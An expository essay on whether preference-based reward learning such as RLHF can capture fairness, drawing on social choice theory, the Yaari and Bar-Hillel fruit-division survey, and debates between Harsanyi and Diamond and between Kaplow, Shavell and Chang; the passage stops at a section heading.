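# Whether preference-based learning can capture fairness and impartiality in AI values

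## Preferences, reward learning and the meanings of fairness

Preference-based learning means training an AI system on people's choices or comparisons instead of on a goal that a programmer writes by hand. It suits tasks whose goals are easier to recognise than to define. For example, most readers can say which of two answers to a medical question is better, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for a good answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

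Many decisions that people might hand to such a system affect several people. A system that divides a budget or ranks patients on a waiting list has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, and most people expect it to do so fairly. It is an open question whether the system can learn fairness from the preferences it is trained on. People hold views about fairness and sometimes act on them, but they also want things for themselves, and even a large collection of those wants doesn't specify how to share. The question belongs to economics, moral philosophy and social choice theory, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. Writers in these fields use both "preference" and "fairness" in several senses.

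### Revealed and stated preferences

A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what a person does. Someone who buys apples every week when pears cost the same reveals a preference for apples. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, for instance in a survey or by clicking on the better of two answers.

Rational choice theory, in economics, assumes that people do whatever best satisfies their preferences. It treats both what people do and what they say as expressions of one utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Machine learning adopted this model but allowed for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the usual version, a person picks option $c$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures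 how consistently the person chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person comes to pick the best option nearly every time. Tan and colleagues object that human errors push choices in particular directions rather than varying at random, because people react to the wording of a choice and feel losses more than gains.

People's circumstances also affect how well their behaviour reflects their preferences. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes two hypothetical scientists who review papers for a conference. One, a professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per review. The other, a postdoctoral researcher who works sixty hours a week and reviews at midnight, writes 400. They may know the field equally well, but a system that equates length with thoroughness will collect more data from the professor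 and serve the professor better. The error disadvantages the person with less time, so a method that infers preferences from behaviour can be unfair even before anyone combines or weighs different people's preferences.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that how an interface displays options influences what people prefer, and that a person's preferences may shift over a long series of comparisons, although training treats the answers as independent.

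### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF mostly relies on stated preferences. A labeller sees a question with two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many such marks to train a reward model, a function that gives any answer a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices. If answer $i$ has score $r_i$ and answer $j$ has score $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is

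$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

This is the noisy choice rule above, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller picked. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.31. If she picked B, it is 1.31, and training shifts the scores more. In the simplest case, the gap between the two scores settles where predicted and observed frequencies agree, so if three in four labellers pick A, the gap is about 1.1.

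If the scores had been 102 and 101, the prediction would still be 0.73, because, as Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter. Comparisons therefore don't determine how high the scores are, which is a problem when comparing the scores of different people. Training on comparisons also loses information about how strongly people feel. In some early projects, labellers marked on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but the training used only which answer they preferred.

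Once the reward model is trained, it scores the language model's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so optimizing for it too heavily can produce answers that score well but that people don't like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers differ more from those it gave before this training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes this method and a common alternative, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

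Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's behaviour, such as how she drives, and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Usually many reward functions fit. A driver who slows down to let others merge may care about them or may only want to avoid damaging her car. Her driving looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires something beyond her behaviour. Tan and colleagues cite a stronger result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that even an algorithm that favours simple explanations cannot rule out, from behaviour alone, that a person is trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

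### Two readings of a preference

Suppose a company asks a user whether she would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted short stories. She says yes. The company then asks whether, taking everything into account, the chatbot should do this, and she says no, because it would harm the authors. Her answers are consistent, because the first question was about her own enjoyment and the second was about what would be best overall.

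Tan and colleagues use the copyright case to separate two kinds of preference. Self-regarding, or welfare, preferences concern how a person's own life goes and leave out other people's welfare. All-things-considered preferences concern overall goodness and already include the person's social and moral views. Adding up users' answers to the question about enjoyment makes sense if a developer wants to know what would please them, but the total can be badly misleading if the developer wants to know what users think the chatbot should do.

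Labellers in RLHF typically judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and Tan and colleagues describe such choices as judgments about how good something is of its kind. A labeller can find an answer more helpful without wanting it for herself or thinking that the world would be better for it, so the preferences that a training method collects may express neither attitude.

A simple example shows how far the two readings can diverge. Suppose Ann can choose either 10 units of welfare for herself and none for Ben, or 6 units for each. If she counts only her own welfare, she takes the 10. If she adds Ben's welfare to her own with weight $w$, the even split is worth $6 + 6w$ to her, and she prefers it once $w$ exceeds two thirds. At $w = 1$ she is impartial between herself and Ben, but she is also indifferent between 12 units for herself with none for Ben and 6 for each, since both total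 12. Giving others' welfare the same weight as one's own is therefore different from caring about equality.

Preferences that concern other people are not always benign. *Whose?* uses the economist Amartya Sen's term "nosy" for preferences about other people's affairs, and gives the example of a reviewer who wants junior colleagues to handle the tedious papers. A method that collects all-things-considered preferences to capture people's sense of fairness will also collect preferences like this one.

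### What people call fair

A decision-maker gives each person equal weight when a benefit to Ann counts exactly as much as the same benefit to Ben. This is close to what philosophers mean by impartiality, which is judging without giving weight to who a person is, oneself included. One test is to swap the names. An outcome with 8 units of benefit for Ann and 2 for Ben must rank exactly as high as one with 2 for Ann and 8 for Ben. A decision-maker can meet this condition and still choose a very unequal outcome.

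Equality of outcome requires that people get equal results. Whether they do depends heavily on what one measures, because equal sums of money can leave a sick person worse off than a healthy one.

A fair procedure gives everyone the same rules or the same chance, regardless of the outcome. *Whose?* shows how this can conflict with equal results. Reviewers bid for papers they want to review, and the system treats every bid alike, but senior reviewers bid more shrewdly and get the better papers. Giving extra weight to junior reviewers' bids would even out the results, but then the same bid would count for more or less depending on who made it. People who disagree about which of these systems is unfair may still agree on all the facts.

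### Scoring a whole distribution

A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one score for the whole distribution. Three are common:

- The sum adds the utilities: $u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$. Economists often defend it with a theorem by John Harsanyi.
- Maximin looks only at the lowest utility, $\min(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, and picks the option where that number is highest.
- The Nash product multiplies the utilities: $u_1 \times u_2 \times \dots \times u_n$.

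The table applies them to three plans for three people.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 14 | 9 | 1 | **24** | 1 | 126 |
| Plan B | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 | 4 | **280** |
| Plan C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | **5** | 150 |

All three functions pass the name-swapping test, but each selects a different plan because they treat inequality differently. Under the sum, a unit counts the same whoever receives it, so Ann's and Ben's larger gains in plan A outweigh Cara's loss. Maximin ranks plan C above plan B because Cara gains one unit, even though Ann loses 4 and Ben loses 2. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's. It gives a score of zero to any plan that leaves someone with zero. None of the three functions rewards equality for its own sake. A plan that gave everyone 2 units would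 be perfectly equal, but all three would rank it below plan C.

The contrast also appears in experiments with artificial agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares training methods in Clean Up, a game in which agents must keep a river clean so that apples grow. The method selected for its total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare score of 65. The method selected for its Nash score produced 1,353 apples and a score of 270. The harvests differ by less than four per cent, well within the variation between runs, but the agents shared them very differently. The Nash score can also be misleading. In another game, Commons Harvest, the settings selected for their Nash score made the agents equal by cutting what they produced.

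All of these calculations assume that Ann's utilities can be compared with Cara's, but people's choices alone don't show how to compare them. If we add 10 to each of Cara's utilities, she would still make the same choices. The sum still selects plan A, but maximin and the Nash product now select it too, because Cara is no longer the worst off under that plan. If we instead multiply her original utilities by 10, the Nash product keeps its ranking, but the sum switches to plan C. Bradley-Terry scores do have a unit, but it reflects how consistently a person chooses. Someone who chooses erratically gets scores that are close together, however much she cares. Tan and colleagues grant that some comparisons between people are easy, such as one person's discomfort in a mask against another's severe illness, but they add that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory does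 not provide.

### Where fairness could enter a trained system

Fairness could enter through the preferences that developers collect. Developers choose whom to ask and how to word the question, and the wording can determine whether people say what they want for themselves or what they think is best all things considered. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the choice of whose feedback to gather as a welfare problem in its own right, that of dividing a limited amount of human labelling so that the system learns each group's preferences well enough.

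Fairness could also enter through the rule that combines the preferences. The same paper cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who learn a separate reward for each party and then train one system on the sum, the Nash product or the lowest utility. Ordinary RLHF also combines preferences, by fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

Finally, developers could place a constraint on the result. *Whose?* gives the general form as maximizing total utility, provided that no group falls below a set floor. In the table, a floor of 4 excludes plan A, and plan B has the largest total of the remaining plans. A floor of 5 leaves only plan C. The learned utilities are the same throughout, and the floor is not derived from them.

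The cases test three claims. The first is that preferences can encode fairness, so a system that learned people's preferences well enough would also learn fairness. The second is that impartiality sometimes requires equal shares, or equal chances, even when people's preferences are unequal and another division would satisfy them better. The third is that reward learning needs a separate fairness constraint. Someone could accept this third claim and still agree that preferences can encode fairness, since labellers may have fair-minded preferences that the question doesn't elicit or that disappear when developers pool the answers. Someone who thinks that equality sometimes overrides preferences could still expect a reward model to learn this from people who believe it.

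## Dividing fruit between two people with different needs and tastes

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) reports a survey from around 1980 that asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who had no earlier claim to the fruit and could not trade it afterwards. Respondents marked the division they thought most just on a list of five. Most of them were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, aged between 18 and 23, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination. They were spectators with no stake in the result, so their answers expressed views about justice rather than a wish for fruit. Each respondent saw only one version of the problem, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel could change a single detail and compare the groups.

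### Needs, tastes and beliefs

In the needs version, doctors have determined that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men value the fruit only for its vitamin F and want as much of the vitamin as possible.

In the tastes version, Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. They are in the same income-tax bracket, so wealth is unlikely to explain why they would pay different amounts.

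In the beliefs version, nobody knows how much vitamin F the fruits contain. Jones believes a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams and an avocado contains none, while Smith believes each contains 50.

In every version, Jones gets a benefit of $100x$ from $x$ grapefruit and $y$ avocados, and Smith gets $50x + 50y$. The benefit is measured in milligrams in the first version, cents in the second, and milligrams that each man believes he is getting in the third. The table gives the benefits and the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

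| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones | Benefit to Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | **82** | 28 | **51** |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
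| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2 | **35** | 7 |

The needs version had 163 respondents, the tastes version 122 and the beliefs version 145.

### Equal fruit, equal benefit and the greatest total

In the needs version, an equal split gives each man six grapefruit and six avocados, which provide each of them with 600 milligrams. But Jones gains nothing from his avocados. If he trades all six to Smith for two grapefruit, both men gain 200 milligrams and end up with 800. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The total is greatest when Jones gets every grapefruit, because each one gives him 100 milligrams and would give Smith only 50. The total is then 1,800 milligrams, of which Smith gets a third.

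Dividing the fruit equally also gives the two men equal benefit, but only 600 each instead of 800 each. Under a rule that only shrank the gap between them, the two divisions would therefore be equally good. Maximin, which maximizes the benefit to the worse-off person, favors 800 each, the division that 82 per cent of respondents chose.

One model of bargaining also gives 800 milligrams each, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel weakened Smith's metabolism to see which rule people were following. When Smith gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, maximin gives him 8 grapefruit and all the avocados, leaving each man with 400 milligrams. The division stays the same under every other rule they examined. Again 82 per cent of the 146 respondents chose the maximin division, even though it reduces Jones's share because of a change in Smith's body.

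Respondents were willing to compensate Smith only up to a point. In a further version, Smith gets 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so the men benefit equally, at about 200 milligrams each, if Jones gets two grapefruit and Smith gets all the other fruit. Of 52 respondents, 38 per cent chose this division. Another 27 per cent gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which provides Jones with 600 milligrams and Smith with 164. Moving from that division to equal benefit, Jones would lose 400 milligrams and Smith would gain 36. Under maximin, any such exchange is an improvement, however small Smith's gain is relative to Jones's loss, but most respondents did not choose equal benefit.

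### Why the same numbers get different answers

When the men differed in taste rather than in need, support for equal benefit dropped from 82 to 28 per cent. Lowering Smith's figure to 20 widened the contrast. Only 6 per cent of 102 respondents then chose the division that would compensate Smith for enjoying fruit less, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel count that 47 per cent as consistent with utilitarianism, which here means maximizing total enjoyment. It is also consistent with a kind of equality. Suppose each man starts with six of each fruit and they trade at market prices. Smith will swap grapefruit for avocados one for one, and Jones wants to get rid of his avocados, so Jones ends up with 12 grapefruit and Smith with 12 avocados. Neither envies the other's share. Respondents may have wanted to maximize enjoyment or to give each man a dozen fruit that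 he likes, and the survey cannot distinguish these motives.

The beliefs version produced the most support for dividing the fruit equally, at 34 per cent. The fruits' actual contents are the same for both men, so their different beliefs give neither a greater need. But both would still agree to trade away from equal shares. To remove this incentive to trade, Yaari and Bar-Hillel described an inheritance of exactly $1,000. Reuben is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200, his brother Simeon is convinced that it is worth $800, and neither will ever learn what the other received. Of 62 people, 52 per cent gave each brother $500. The others gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would get half of what he thought the estate was worth.

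Another version shows that labels such as "need" and "taste" don't fully explain people's choices. Jones needs vitamin F, which only grapefruit contain, but his body needs half a milligram of vitamin G to use each milligram of it. Smith needs only vitamin G, which only avocados contain. The men again differ in their needs, and the possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original needs version. Yet among 110 respondents, 37 per cent supported 800 each, compared with 82 per cent in the original, and 38 per cent supported 1,200 and 600, compared with 2 per cent. (A design error left 900 and 750 off the list.) Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't try to explain the change. It may matter that the 1,200 and 600 division now gives each man six avocados, the only fruit both can use.

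Suppose a developer fitted scores to these answers using the noisy choice rule. In the needs version, the division with 800 each would score about 3.7 points above the division that gives Jones all the grapefruit, since $\ln(82/2) \approx 3.7$. In the tastes version, it would score about 0.2 points below. A model that received only Jones's and Smith's utilities would get identical input in both cases, so it could not match both sets of answers, though a model that read the whole question could. The respondents' preferences about the division therefore reflect their views on fairness, but Jones's and Smith's own preferences for fruit do not.

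The applicants answered during an examination, so they may have looked for a correct solution. The list also showed how much vitamin each man would get, which may have drawn their attention to equal numbers. However, groups of economists in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the original needs version. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge having no evidence that people would divide real fruit this way, and Herreiner and Puppe's later questionnaire on dividing goods has the same limit. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), a follow-up with Yaari, reports the same pattern. When needs differ, people give more to the person who gets less out of each unit, and when tastes differ, they give more to the person who gets more out of it.

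### The argument for overriding unequal preferences

Some philosophers go further than most of these respondents did. They hold that an impartial decision-maker should sometimes insist on equal shares even when people's preferences are unequal and another division would satisfy them better. This argument can be applied to the tastes version.

1. Jones and Smith have no earlier claim to the fruit, and an impartial decision-maker gives each of them equal weight.
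2. Wanting something more strongly, or being harder to satisfy, does not by itself give a person a stronger claim.
3. Jones and Smith differ only in what they want for themselves.
4. People with equal claims should receive equal shares.
5. Jones and Smith should therefore receive equal shares, even if another division would satisfy their preferences better.

Giving the two men equal weight doesn't by itself lead to equal shares, since adding up their enjoyment also counts them equally and gives Jones all the grapefruit. The argument for equal shares also needs the premise that how strongly someone wants the fruit doesn't determine how strong their claim to it is. Three arguments support this premise.

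The philosopher T. M. Scanlon states the claim most directly in *Preference and urgency* (1975). He calls a standard for comparing outcomes subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards give deeply counterintuitive results about whose claims are urgent. Someone might willingly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but it doesn't follow that other people have as much reason to help him build it as they would have to help him eat. The survey partly fits this view, since respondents compensated Smith for a poor metabolism but mostly declined to compensate him for a weak appetite. Scanlon also concedes that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The circularity might arise if people decide which interests are urgent by asking which ones others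 ought to help with.

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered people with expensive wants. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention his example of a sculptor who needs very costly materials. Suppose he needs $4 of bronze to get the satisfaction a sketcher gets from $1 of paper, and the two share $100. Making them equally satisfied would require giving the sculptor $80 and the sketcher $20. Many people see no reason why the sketcher should pay for the sculptor's choice of art. Dworkin favoured giving people equal resources and letting them trade, which leaves the sculptor to bear the cost of his own wants.

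The example can support either side, because it is unclear whether the sculptor has a taste, a need or a productive use for bronze. Yaari and Bar-Hillel observe that most real cases are mixed in this way. A question about fruit can simply stipulate that two people differ only in what they want, but this is hard to establish in other cases.

Sen was concerned about people who have learned to want little. He wrote that someone who has lived with misfortune and few opportunities may accept deprivation more easily than someone who grew up with more. Imagine two people who feel the cold equally and must share 12 blankets. One grew up in comfort and wants nine. The other grew up poor and wants three. Giving them nine and three satisfies both completely, so it equalizes and maximizes satisfaction. But it leaves the second person colder because she grew up poor. Preferences like hers are called adaptive,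 and a system trained on them would reproduce the disadvantage that shaped them.

### Equal shares of what?

The argument concludes that people should get equal shares without specifying what the shares consist of, and its force depends on the answer.

If the shares consist of satisfaction, the argument does not require a decision-maker to consider anything beyond preferences. Someone who wants to make Jones and Smith equally satisfied has to learn how much each of them likes fruit, just as someone who wants to maximize total satisfaction does, but combines that information differently. A developer could learn both men's utilities from their choices, given some way to compare them, and then apply maximin instead of the sum. Equality here overrides the larger total. Equalizing satisfaction also gives the sculptor his $80 and the person who grew up poor her three blankets, the results Dworkin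 and Sen object to.

Equality of resources does not depend on how much people like what they get, so anyone can count out six grapefruit and six avocados without asking Jones or Smith anything. Equality in meeting needs depends on facts about people's bodies and circumstances, and on a judgment about which of their wants are needs. Either standard could justify giving each person six blankets, whatever the two say they want, so both are overrides in the full sense. The two standards can also conflict. In the needs version, trading from equal shares leaves Smith with 600 milligrams and Jones with 1,200, and only 2 per cent of respondents called that division just. Dworkin dealt with disabilities separately, by asking what insurance people would have bought against them, so the low figure is evidence against equal resources only when nothing else corrects for differences in need.

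Only 9 per cent of survey respondents chose to give Jones and Smith the same fruit when their tastes differed, and only 12 per cent did when Smith's enjoyment was lower still. Most people would not give Jones six avocados that he detests just to make their shares identical.

### Levelling down

The levelling-down objection is that if equality is good for its own sake, then making the better-off person worse off seems to do some good even when nobody gains. In the version where Smith gets 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, suppose that Jones has all 12 grapefruit and Smith has all 12 avocados. Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith about 109. Throwing away 11 of Jones's grapefruit would nearly close the gap, but Smith would gain nothing, and it is hard to see how the result would be fairer.

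Some egalitarians accept that the smaller gap is an improvement in one respect but say the harm to Jones outweighs it. Others stop comparing people and care instead about how badly off the worst-off person is, which gives no reason to discard grapefruit. Maximin avoids the objection this way, and it is also the rule respondents followed most closely when needs differed.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised a more general difficulty in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). They argue that every rule that gives weight to anything besides people's utilities conflicts with the Pareto principle. In the form they use, the principle holds that if everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better.

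Suppose a decision-maker cares about both total vitamins and equal shares. She scores each division by adding up the milligrams both men get and subtracting 30 points for each extra grapefruit or avocado that one man gets over the other. In the original needs version, equal shares score 1,200, with no deduction. The division that gives each man 800 milligrams totals 1,600, but one man gets 4 more grapefruit and the other gets 12 more avocados, so she subtracts 480 and the score falls to 1,120. She therefore ranks equal shares higher, although both men prefer the other division.

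Thirty points is a heavy penalty. A lighter one would avoid the problem in this case, but not in all cases. Suppose each person is exactly as well off in outcome A as in outcome B, and the decision-maker ranks A higher because its shares are more equal. If B then gains a little of something everyone likes, but too little to overtake A in the ranking, everyone prefers B and the rule still ranks A first. The proof requires a continuity condition, which ensures that a small enough addition exists. It also requires a rule that assigns a single number to each complete description of the world, as a reward model that scores whole outcomes does. The result does not apply to maximin, the sum or the Nash product, because they use only utilities.

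How much this matters depends on how good a reason unanimous preference is for choosing a division, and the beliefs version gives grounds for doubt. Jones and Smith would both move from equal shares to the division that gives Jones nine grapefruit, because each expects to get more vitamin. But Jones believes the move would cut Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300, and Smith believes it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest that two morally serious people might each refuse the trade for the other's sake. They also mention the reply that it may not be Jones's business to protect Smith from beliefs that Jones considers absurd.

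### The reply of Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) replied to Kaplow and Shavell in a comment. They accept the result for a single society in which everyone's utility function is fixed. But they object that welfarism, the view that only utilities matter, is usually understood in social choice theory to also require the same rule for ranking utilities in every society, whatever its members' utility functions. To establish welfarism in this sense, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, including that rankings are transitive and that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on other information.

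Two hypothetical islands face the fruit problem with the same numbers. On one, the numbers describe how people's bodies absorb a vitamin, and the islanders follow maximin. On the other, they describe how much people enjoy fruit, and the islanders maximize the total. Each island uses only utilities and never chooses an option when everyone there prefers another. Yet across the two islands, the choice between maximin and the total depends on whether the utilities come from needs or tastes, which is information about something other than utility. The survey respondents behaved somewhat like this, favouring equal benefit for needs and moving away from it for tastes.

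In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept the point but call it irrelevant to their purpose. The ideas of fairness they criticize, such as fitting the punishment to the crime, are meant to guide decisions within one society. Someone who believes that punishment should fit the crime would not be satisfied if each society considered only utilities and the idea was reflected only in differences between societies. The same is true of needs and tastes. People on a single island have both, and the original proof applies to a rule that gives needs separate weight when ranking outcomes there.

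*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000) had already proposed a solution for the single society. It describes rules that begin with whatever a theory of fairness recommends and depart from it only when everyone prefers an alternative. People have a right to the fair outcome, but they can waive it together. Suppose that the theory recommends equal fruit in the needs version. Both men gain if they move to 800 milligrams each, or to 900 and 750, so they can give up their equal shares for either division. Giving Jones all the grapefruit would raise the total by 600 milligrams but leave Smith with the same 600 milligrams as before, so Smith would not prefer it and the equal shares would stand.

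Such a rule gives up the assumptions behind the proof, so it can satisfy the Pareto principle and still use information about fairness. Kaplow and Shavell object that the rule lets the smallest saving in administrative costs outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang responds that this happens only when everybody agrees to the exchange, including those whom the unfairness would affect. Kaplow and Shavell also call it absurd that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Chang thinks taking a right seriously involves this, since what people are willing to give up depends on what they could otherwise insist on. A reward model could follow his rule only if its input included the other available options along with the one it was scoring.

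These objections leave a narrower override argument than the original conclusion about equal shares. Equality of satisfaction is still defensible, but as a way of combining preferences. An equal division of fruit is hard to defend when both people would rather trade, except perhaps where their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs. A claim to equal resources, or to having one's needs met equally, can still override a larger total and another person's stronger wish, as long as the people who hold the claim may waive it together.

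Sen's case raises a problem for the waiver. Suppose the two people each start with a right to six blankets. The one who grew up poor wants only three, so she would trade the rest for a cup of tea, which the other would gladly supply. Both prefer the exchange, and Chang's rule permits it. Anyone who thinks she should keep all six has to set aside her current preferences and rely on an objective standard of what she needs. Scanlon thought we use such a standard but could not conclusively justify it.

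## Tossing a coin for a good that cannot be shared

Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. But whether it tosses a coin or just picks Ann, one patient gets the kidney and the other goes without. If the toss is fairer, that must be because of how the hospital chooses, which adding up utilities cannot capture.

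### Harsanyi's theorem

A well-known argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Giving Ann the kidney for certain is a prospect, and so is tossing a coin for it. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so each person ranks prospects by expected utility.
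2. The preferences of a planner who decides for everyone satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too.

It follows that the planner's utility $W$ is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + b$$

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's original proof faulty but supply another.

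The kidney case shows why the premises lead to a sum. Suppose each patient gets a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and that a drug would instead give each of them 0.5 for certain. Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.5 with either the coin toss or the drug, so by the third premise the planner must be indifferent between the two. By the second premise, the planner values the toss at the average of its two possible results. The value of the drug's result, (0.5, 0.5), must therefore be halfway between the values of the toss's results, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same reasoning applies to any other mixture, and only a weighted sum fits them all. Maximin does not fit, because it scores the drug at 0.5 and both results of the toss at 0.

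As *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains, the theorem allows unequal weights, so some people's utilities may count for more than others'. The third premise even allows a weight of zero or below. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, makes every weight positive with a stronger premise, that the planner prefers any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

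### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). The table shows the case behind his objection, with equal weights.

| | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the kidney | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give Ben the kidney | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

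The sum is the same in every row, so a planner who maximizes it has no reason to toss the coin. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject one of the premises.

The preference for the coin conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which is part of expected utility theory. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if their results are equally good however chance turns out. The alternative to tossing the coin here is giving Ann the kidney outright. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney either way. If it lands tails, Ben gets the kidney under the toss and Ann gets it under the alternative, and these results are equally good because the patients' claims are equal. The principle therefore implies that the toss is exactly as good as picking Ann. A planner who prefers the toss has to give up only the assumption that her own ranking obeys the sure-thing principle. She can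 still accept that Ann and Ben each maximize expected utility, and respect their unanimous preferences.

### Two replies

Harsanyi's *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) defended the principle as an "absolutely compelling" requirement of rationality for serious policy decisions. On this view, a toss can help only indirectly, for instance by preventing favouritism. It implies that if everyone already trusted the hospital to be impartial, Ben would have no complaint when it picked Ann without a toss, which many people find hard to accept.

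But there is a good argument on Harsanyi's side. Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. The hospital can now hand her the kidney or toss again. If tossing is better than giving it to her outright, the hospital should keep tossing, and nobody will ever get the kidney. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, but that is a fact about the past, and the outcomes so far include only who ends up with the kidney.

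The philosopher John Broome replies that such facts are part of the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her" are then different outcomes and can differ in value. Suppose that losing without a toss is worse for the loser by 0.2. Picking Ann then gives a total of 0.8, while the toss still gives 1. The planner can therefore prefer the toss and still obey the sure-thing principle. She stops after one toss because Ben has had his chance.

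This reply has problems too. If every difference in how an outcome came about can change its value, a planner can justify any pattern of choices, and the sure-thing principle no longer rules anything out. Deciding which differences matter requires a theory of fairness. Expected utility theory also assumes that the planner can rank every lottery over outcomes, including a certainty that Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss. No such prospect exists, since a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. If the unfairness is to count in a sum of individual utilities, the lack of a toss must also make Ben worse off, even if he never hears about it.

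### Before and after the toss

A planner could instead accept Diamond's objection and judge the chances people have before the coin lands. Economists call this criterion ex ante, and a criterion that judges the results afterwards ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a planner can adopt both criteria when the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty in general, where Harsanyi's theorem fails.

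Maximin comes in both forms. A planner can work out each person's expected utility and take the lowest, or find the lowest utility in each possible result and average those. The table shows both methods for the single kidney and for a case in which the hospital has two kidneys from one donor, with an even chance that both will work or both will fail.

| | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum |
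|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the one kidney | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the one kidney | 0.5 | 0 |
| Transplant two kidneys that both work or both fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum of expected utilities ranks the toss above picking Ann, because the toss raises Ben's chance from nothing to a half. The expected minimum ranks the two equally, because someone always ends up with nothing. However, the minimum of expected utilities gives the same score to a toss that always leaves one patient without a kidney and to a gamble that the patients win or lose together. Someone who cares about both chances and results could average the two scores, which ranks the toss above picking Ann but below the shared gamble.

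Whether to toss a coin also depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose the good is $100, and a half chance of it is worth only $40 to Ann or Ben because both dislike risk. The planner thinks giving $100 to one and nothing to the other is as good as giving each $45. Since the toss is worth only $40 to each, she should give the money to one of them without tossing. The toss is better only if the planner dislikes inequality more than Ann and Ben dislike risk.

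### Lotteries for unequal claims

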